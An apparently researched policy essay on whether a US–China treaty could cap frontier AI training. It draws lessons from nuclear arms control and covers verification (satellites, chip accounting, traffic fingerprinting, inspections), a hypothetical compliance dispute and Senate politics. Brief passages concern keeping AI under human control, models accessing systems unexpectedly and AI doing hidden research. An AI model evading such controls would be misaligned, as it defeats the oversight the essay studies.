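The most unusual part of the draft is its ban on research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars would still be allowed. The ban responds to improvements in methods, which cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and sixteen hidden chips could train it in under three weeks instead of four years.

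Governments would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that anyone training a model in the monitored range used only approved methods. Even so, compliance with these rules would be much harder to check than compliance with the four nuclear treaties, which mostly limited objects that satellites or inspectors could count. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep a compute cap meaningful.

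Countries outside the agreement would be a serious problem. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but no other country did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The coalition would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would also keep chips and chip-making equipment from states that refused, and could impose sanctions and visa bans. Against a state that kept working towards superintelligence, members could turn to "other means at their disposal", which might include sabotage or military force. The INF Treaty had no such measures, so when other countries declined to join its ban, the United States and Russia could only accept that or leave.

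A country that quit the draft agreement could also begin a large training run soon afterwards, because it would still have its chips. Russian deputies had a similar complaint about the warheads that START II let the United States store. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would also lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on detection and enforcement.

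Unlike the nuclear limits that survived bad relations, the draft would require a large change from both sides. Both countries would stop their most advanced AI work, and the United States would give up its lead. The paper acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist and proposes starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty. But the longer the cap is delayed, the less it would limit what models can do. By the paper's estimate of progress, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 would match one trained a year earlier with 3 × 10²⁴, an amount not far below what DeepSeek-R1 used.

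### The turn towards pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter asked only for the means to slow down, whereas the MIRI draft would prohibit large training runs.

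Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios. Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives more detail. It proposes American legislation and opposes a general pause. One of its measures would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the end of November, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

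Support from direct competitors is significant. A company that slows down alone loses ground, so each may sincerely prefer a slower race and still refuse to go first. But none of these statements obliges anyone to slow down, and an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. If the American lead is still about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of it unless Chinese developers waited too. Pacing therefore needs Chinese cooperation almost as much as a halt does, even though it is a much smaller restriction.

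### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one narrow point about AI, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, both sides left the coordination mainly to their trade negotiators, who already met often. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

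US and Chinese teams held talks on AI in September, alongside trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes a meeting in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. American officials proposed a regular dialogue in which the two governments could notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

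Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote the next day that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from the official American fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, planned the next round for November at the latest, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" here is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not for the far more powerful systems that the MIRI draft would forbid.

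The Chinese side confirmed the dialogue, the November round and the incident channel in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the leaders' talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), adds Xi's view that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that "AI must be kept under human control". The White House said both leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese texts still use "AI".

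Lonergan points out that the measures have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI work. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They are vague even by that standard. New START specified which changes each side had to report, whereas the published wording on AI does not define an incident or oblige either government to report one.

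The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to involve humans in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He left the scope unclear, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. Under the second version, an army could let AI choose targets by itself once a human had started the operation.

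In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day does not mention AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

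So far, the public evidence for the military understanding comes mostly from Bessent. If he described it correctly, it is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armed forces use AI and would not limit how powerful either country's models could be. Neither Bessent's reported remarks nor Xinhua's account mentions the AI dialogue session that the two governments had planned for November.

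### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collected the objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Private companies do much of the AI research, AI is digital and hard to detect, and it develops quickly and unpredictably. Experts also disagree much more about how dangerous AI is than about the dangers of nuclear weapons.

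The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit, but a government that signed an AI agreement would have to make private companies obey it. Replacing the missiles banned by START II would have been expensive for Russia, but no business depended on selling access to them. A limit on frontier AI could reduce developers' future revenue and deprive their customers of products they wanted, so it would probably face more organised opposition at home than a missile treaty.

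Because AI models can be copied, a violation is harder to undo. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch the other side destroy a missile and know it was gone. A trained model is a set of numbers in computer files, and other copies may remain after one is deleted. An agreement would therefore have to prevent a forbidden model from being trained, because no one could reliably get rid of it afterwards.

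The speed of AI development is a problem even before anyone signs a treaty. Negotiators took more than six years to complete SALT II. If methods kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 700 in six years. A compute cap set at the start of such talks would do very little to limit capabilities by the end.

The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for models. Like the material for nuclear bombs, advanced chips are physical, costly and difficult to make, and a country without them cannot easily train a frontier model. But chips also run ordinary AI services, so an agreement would have to control how people use them as well as who has them.

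Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds, arguing that writers often use nuclear history for purposes that do not require AI to resemble a bomb. They borrow concepts from it to describe rivalry, as in "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which rival powers deter each other from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. Nuclear history also shows that governments sometimes take radical ideas seriously. Between 1944 and 1951, American and foreign leaders discussed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation, an idea that would have seemed naive in normal times.

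The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would have the same reason to refuse an AI agreement that locked in the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

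Part of this defence is weak because Hatz counts it as a useful lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. By that standard, almost any comparison would be worth making. The analogy is stronger when it concerns governments rather than the technology. A treaty on AI would need the same 67 votes in a full Senate as a treaty on missiles, and a president could drop an informal promise about AI as easily as Reagan dropped SALT II's limits.

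## Could an AI agreement be checked well enough to last?

Three nuclear treaties had different verification problems. Senators doubted that American sensors could detect enough to verify compliance with SALT II. The United States accused Russia of a specific violation of the INF Treaty but never published evidence that could settle the matter. Russia blocked inspections under New START for political reasons, although they had worked for nine years. Whether an AI agreement would have the same problems depends largely on what it tried to limit.

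### What satellites and sales records would show

Large data centres are hard to hide. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, which requires power lines and a substation that satellites can photograph. Sixteen H100s, the most the MIRI draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Current methods can find a large data centre, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), but it is unclear whether they would work for a facility the size of a single rack.

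Governments could also count chips by having inspectors compare production and sales records with what owners declare, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes. But even small gaps would matter. If the records showed five million chips and owners could account for 98 percent of them, the missing 100,000, working together at half their theoretical speed, could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. A data centre holding all of them would be big enough to notice. Scattering them would make them harder to find, but also harder to use for one training run. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume for safety's sake that developers will overcome the difficulty of training on scattered chips.

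A newer method checks a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates both this method and on-site inspection as highly effective, but classes the location check as novel and not invasive, and inspection as established and invasive. It recommends testing such checks in export controls before a larger agreement has to rely on them.

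None of this shows what a computation is for. A busy data centre might be training a new model, running an old one for customers or doing permitted medical research. Harack and colleagues conclude that other states cannot reliably tell which from outside, so the state under scrutiny has to help. Missiles in silos posed a similar problem, which SALT II solved by counting every launcher of a given type as MIRVed. An equivalent rule for AI would treat every large data centre as training a forbidden model, which would ban ordinary AI services too.

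Limits on research would be even harder to check. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of the innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, half the number that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. But Scher also expects AI systems, which are easier to hide than people, to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect.

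A senator with John Glenn's doubts about SALT II could therefore be fairly confident that the United States would notice a very large secret data centre, but would have little reason to believe it could also catch a small team doing banned research.

### Inspectors, proofs and hardware

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the United States and China might check each other's commitments. It draws on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could work together on verification, and examines how to turn a broad goal into a claim that someone can check. For instance, a promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague, but inspectors could test a claim that no training run at a certain site exceeded 10²⁵ operations in June. The paper also discusses three complementary approaches, which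 it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. According to the paper, the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Other recent work gives examples that fit each label.

**Oversight** depends on people with access. Under AI Frontiers' proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine the chips, and read code, internal messages and records of chip use, but not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a domestic precedent, having kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide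 continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which include destroying sample chips to test them and watching for active deception, are not yet feasible.

Whistleblowers could report what inspectors miss. Scher suggests copying the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants' families. Rewards would probably work better against a company breaking its own country's law than against a secret government programme, where informants would risk much worse than dismissal.

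**Proof** lets a data centre show something about its work without revealing the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recorder that captures all the data entering and leaving a site. The recorder reduces the data to hashes, short codes that don't reveal the data but change if anyone alters it, and timestamps each one. If inspectors later ask what the site was doing on a certain night, the operator has to show that a declared job matches that night's hashes, which it could not do if it had been running something else.

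This method exposes far less than whole-lab inspection, and it has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can already convince an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But the fingerprinting method doesn't cover undeclared sites. AI Frontiers also accepts that privacy-preserving tools are not yet robust against a government determined to defeat them, so it prefers human inspectors.

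**Infrastructure** means building checks into the machines and buildings. Harack and colleagues propose installing simple verification devices in data centres and setting up a separate data centre that both governments have examined and trust. A country could test confidential material there and release only the result. Because secrecy would depend on the equipment, each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated what such investment could achieve.

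| What an agreement would cover | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The third row matters most for a compute cap, and its "yes" depends on an effort that the United States and China have not announced. The AI measures they agreed to in September 2026 include no verification. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in August that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification.

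### Weights, trade secrets and armies

Coe and Vaynman's theory, that rivals reject inspections which reveal more than cheating, applies especially strongly to AI. Counting the warheads on an American missile did not give a Russian inspector the missile, but anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. To prevent copying, inspectors could test the weights where they are stored or in the jointly trusted data centre.

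Trade secrets are harder to protect because an inspector can remember a training method without copying any files. Scher describes one possible answer, an AI reviewer that reads a company's code and reports only whether the code breaks a rule. Both governments would have to trust the reviewer and be sure it had read the real code.

AI Frontiers argues that whole-lab inspection would expose fewer new secrets than it seems, since employees move between companies, researchers publish, and a state can bribe insiders or break into networks. That is probably true of many secrets, but it will not persuade a company to hand over the rest. Theft is slow and uncertain, and a company can try to prevent it, whereas inspection would give the rival government's staff reliable access every day.

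Military use of AI may be the hardest to check. If an agreement exempted military data centres, a government could move a forbidden training run into one, but inspecting them might reveal how the other side's armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals to cope with secret uses inside data centres, but they doubt that states would accept detailed checks on AI in weapons.

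### The bioweapons protocol of 2001

Governments faced a similar choice over the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no verification measures. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some, and by 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had produced a 218-page compromise. The final session opened on 23 July. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 states involved supported Toth's text as the basis for agreement.

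On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States would not accept the text even with changes. His speech, the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), relied heavily on a comparison with chemical weapons. Plants that can make the ingredients for chemical weapons are limited in number and have recognisable equipment, so inspectors can visit them all, and any undeclared plant is suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and they kept changing. Inspectors could visit only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

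Mahley also argued that inspections would harm innocent companies. A factory's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient. A competitor or hostile government could make a false accusation that a company could refute only by exposing such details. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, and Mahley thought the protocol would expose its secrets while still letting a cheat hide work at sites that did not have to be declared.

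Mahley expected inspectors to learn a great deal at honest sites and almost nothing at dishonest ones. These objections are compatible if only the dishonest sites prepare for the visit. Pearson and his co-authors called the US decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments" in the subtitle of their reply, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador, had told a House subcommittee two weeks earlier that the protocol was imperfect but would still make the United States safer, according to the introduction to Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

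Politics probably influenced the decision as well. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report that the Bush administration's review found 37 problems with the draft. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that no other country at the talks opposed the protocol, but most were unwilling to go on without the United States. The delegates could not agree on a final report because they disagreed about whether it should blame Washington.

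Large AI data centres resemble the chemical plants in Mahley's comparison, since they are few, recognisable and suspicious if undeclared. Small AI experiments are more like biology, because many ordinary laboratories and offices could run them. A cap on large training runs would therefore avoid his main objection, but a ban on research would not. His worry about trade secrets applies to both measures, and AI companies have at least as much to lose as drug companies did in 2001.

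### The case for confidence and the case for doubt

Optimists can make a good argument without assuming any new technology. Few companies train frontier models, they need thousands of traceable chips, and they already keep detailed logs. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases through years of bad relations. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that independent auditors could check whether companies keep to limits on how they develop and deploy frontier models. Checking also doesn't have to be perfect. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) sets the more realistic goal of making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

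Sceptics answer that nuclear inspectors had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the INF Treaty's detector, which told banned SS-20 missiles from identical-looking SS-25s by the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show that a model is dangerous before it does harm. Inspectors could count the operations used to train a model, but as methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more dangerous one.

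Optimists about verification are more convincing than sceptics on a cap on large training runs, but less convincing on limits on capabilities or research. A cap would be easier to verify, but the size of a training run is a less direct measure of the danger.

### A dispute from accusation to resolution

A hypothetical dispute shows what a consultative commission would need in order to do better than the INF Treaty's commission did. Suppose the United States and China have banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations. China has declared a data centre with 20,000 H100-class chips and said the site only runs existing models. American satellites show that it ran at almost full power, day and night, throughout June. At half their theoretical speed, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations that month, more than twice the cap. The United States accuses China of a forbidden training run.

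The accusation is plausible, but the satellite evidence would look the same if AI agents had been using an existing model all night. The United States can share its images and power estimates, but if an informant inside the company also prompted the complaint, the US government will keep that secret, much as it withheld details of how it had tracked the 9M729. The commission therefore needs evidence from China, preferably recorded before anyone knew there would be a dispute.

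Fingerprints of the site's data traffic would meet this need. China gives the commission a list of June's jobs, and the commission picks ten samples of the site's computing at random. China reruns those parts of the jobs in the jointly trusted data centre, where inspectors see only whether the fingerprints match. A run above the cap would have used at least 38 percent of the month's computing. If the check catches every mismatch, the chance that all ten samples miss such a run is below 1 percent (0.62¹⁰).

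Nine samples match, but China refuses to rerun the tenth because it belongs to a military job. Under the INF Treaty, the two governments would probably have deadlocked here. But the AI treaty in this example limits only the size of a run, so the commission does not need to know what the job was for. Inspectors visit the site and confirm that the job had 2,000 chips separated from the rest. Even at full theoretical speed, those chips could have performed only about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in June, half the cap. The commission checks the traffic record for any sign that the job continued in another month or at another site, finds none, and closes the case.

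If the military job had used 10,000 chips, it could have exceeded the cap, and China would have had to reveal more or remain under suspicion. A treaty that banned certain kinds of research would raise this problem with every secret job, however small. A faulty recorder can also cause a mismatch when no one has cheated, so the commission would need an agreed margin of error and a procedure for repeating tests.

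The INF Treaty's commission lacked most of what this example requires. An AI commission would need permanent technical staff, an agreed way of counting operations, the right to start work at one party's request, and deadlines of days or weeks. It would also need the power to publish its findings without the accused party's consent. If the MIRI draft's executive council could act only by agreement, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft's separate technical body could avoid this only if it were free to report its findings.

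### If one side ends access

No device or inspection procedure can stop a government from expelling inspectors or switching off monitoring equipment. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) observe that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI. Russia's refusal to allow inspections under New START is a clear example of a political obstacle.

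Losing inspectors' access would damage an AI agreement more than a nuclear one. Russia could not have gone far beyond New START's limits without months of visible work at many bases, but a developer can start a forbidden training run in an existing data centre without building anything. From outside, the run might look like ordinary use.

Supporters of an agreement have two main answers. Wagman wants governments to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause, including a loss of human visibility into what AI systems are doing. A treaty could make the expulsion of inspectors another such sign. AI Frontiers adds that if either country revoked access, the other could restrict exports of chips or other essential supplies to slow that country's AI development. This threat might deter a government that had a lot to lose from worse relations, but it would have had little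 effect on Russia in February 2023, when Western sanctions were already severe.

The timetable would also have to be much shorter than New START's, which gave the parties 45 days to reschedule a commission meeting. The data centre in the invented dispute could pass the cap in under twelve days, so in 45 days it could train three forbidden models.

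## Could an AI agreement survive domestic politics?

An American president could accept limits on frontier AI in four legal forms. They differ in the votes they need and in how easily the next president could abandon them.

| Form | Votes needed in Congress | How a later president could leave | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | Notice under the exit clause | New START |
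| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Notice under its terms, but laws passed to carry it out stay in force | SALT I Interim Agreement |
| Executive agreement | None | Notice under its terms | 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches |
| Political commitment | None | An announcement | 2015 Iran nuclear deal |

Suppose one party holds 51 Senate seats and votes together. It would need 16 senators from the other party to approve a treaty, but only nine to get an ordinary resolution past a filibuster, in which opponents block a vote by refusing to end debate. The resolution would also have to pass the House.

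A 1961 law restricts the two forms of agreement that need no vote. It bars the president from committing the United States to militarily significant limits on its forces or weapons without a treaty or new legislation. A cap on commercial AI models probably would not count as such a limit, but a cap that also covered the Pentagon's models might.

A president cannot simply order a private company to stop training a model. Emergency and export laws give him some authority, but companies would challenge any broad use of it in court. A serious limit on AI would therefore almost certainly need an act of Congress, even if the president could make the promise to China without one. That favours seeking approval from both houses, which could accept the agreement and pass the law together. A later president could leave the agreement and enforce the law weakly, but would need Congress to repeal it.

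Needing a two-thirds Senate vote protects a treaty less against a change of president than one might expect. When Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in December 1979 without deciding who has the power to end treaties. George W. Bush and Trump later left the ABM and INF treaties without a Senate vote. A treaty's main advantage is political, because 67 senators from both parties have already supported it.

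### The Iran nuclear deal, 2015–2018

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama made the deal a political commitment. The State Department told Mike Pompeo, then a congressman, that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it.

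Republicans controlled the Senate in 2015, so the Iran nuclear deal would have had no chance as a treaty. Congress had given itself 60 days to review the deal, but could block it only by passing a resolution that Obama could veto. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed. The deal went ahead with the support of 42 senators, 25 fewer than a treaty would have required.

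That March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. He did not have to prove a violation or give notice. Obama had waived most of the American sanctions instead of getting Congress to repeal them, so Trump could restore them without a vote.

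Treaty status alone probably would not have saved the Iran nuclear deal, since Trump gave notice of leaving the INF Treaty nine months after he withdrew from the deal. Even as a political commitment, the deal kept Iran within its main limits from January 2016 until mid-2019, which would be a long time in AI development. But China was a party to the deal and saw how it ended, so its negotiators would have good reason to ask whether an American promise on AI would last after the next president takes office in January 2029.

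### American supporters and opponents

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

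These numbers would help a president who wanted an agreement, but they might not last through a ratification fight. Support for SALT II fell by 29 points in five months, and people who want slower AI may not want Chinese inspectors in American companies. Neither party is widely trusted on AI, either. Labow reports that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither.

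Trump's position on AI regulation has been unclear. On 24 September, the day he met Xi at the White House, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In an interview broadcast on 8 November, he said he did not object to guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated this as a softening. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). These statements are consistent if he accepts light or voluntary measures but rejects binding ones.

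His adviser David Sacks is a firmer opponent. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called fears about AI "a panic". According to Axios, he also dismissed Dario Amodei's latest plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) writes that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

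Sacks's concern about who writes the rules is reasonable, and some people who want regulation share it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) finds the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argues that it might make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

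But this is a reason to have the government write the limits, not to go without them. A waiting period between models would also hold back the leading company the most, which does not fit well with the charge that Amodei wants one for commercial advantage. The more serious political danger is that supporters of limits will split, as they did over SALT II.

### Domestic rules behind a foreign promise

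So far the administration has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which signed for its AI business, xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it only "a start".

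The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies accepted those listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

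The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They do not restrict how large or capable a model may be, and so would not carry out a promise to limit AI development. The auditors could still be useful later, because companies used to outside checks could adapt more easily to checks on training runs.

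Congress has stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Could limit the growth of capabilities or of inputs to development |
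| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would help most in keeping an international promise. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, make companies keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include training compute. A president could agree on a compute cap with China and have the centre impose it on American companies without another vote in Congress. But the next president could have the centre loosen the cap just as easily, unless Congress wrote the number into the law. The MONITOR Act would be less useful, because its approval requirement applies to releases, and a company could still train a model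 that the agreement forbids and use it internally.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it early in 2027, the main rules would start in mid-2028, a few months before a presidential election.

Passage is far from certain. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has also lost its Republican lead sponsor, at least for now. Jay Obernolte of California introduced the original in July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026) but has not formally joined Trahan's revision. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help these bills reach a vote. Trump could still veto any of them, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses, which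 is harder to get than the two thirds of the Senate needed for a treaty.

### What might buy the missing votes

Carter and Obama both promised new weapons to win senators over. The closest equivalent for AI would be more money for military AI, perhaps with an exemption from the cap. This might satisfy senators who fear falling behind China, but it could defeat the agreement's purpose, because China would want the same exemption and inspectors would have the least access to military data centres.

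In return for supporting an agreement, companies might ask for faster permits and cheaper power for data centres, which they could use to run permitted models. The extra chips in these data centres would be harmless while the agreement lasted, but they would make breakout faster if it ended. These concessions would also be unpopular where residents oppose new data centres.

Overriding state AI laws could also win support from companies, which often complain about having to follow different rules in each state. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This concession would not increase anyone's stock of chips, but the politics have changed, and none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. The trade would make sense only if the federal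 limits were at least as strict as the state rules they replaced.

To win votes, a president would do better to offer spending that would still be useful if the agreement collapsed and would not speed up a race. Congress could fund cyber defence, verification equipment and protection of model weights against theft. Senators who distrust China would have their own reasons to want these measures, some of which the agreement would need anyway. Aid for workers who lose jobs to AI might attract other senators, since protecting workers is one of the public's main priorities. New START's modernisation money was also compatible with the treaty's limits, but it did not win Jon Kyl's vote, so a president would be wise to get firm commitments before agreeing to the spending.

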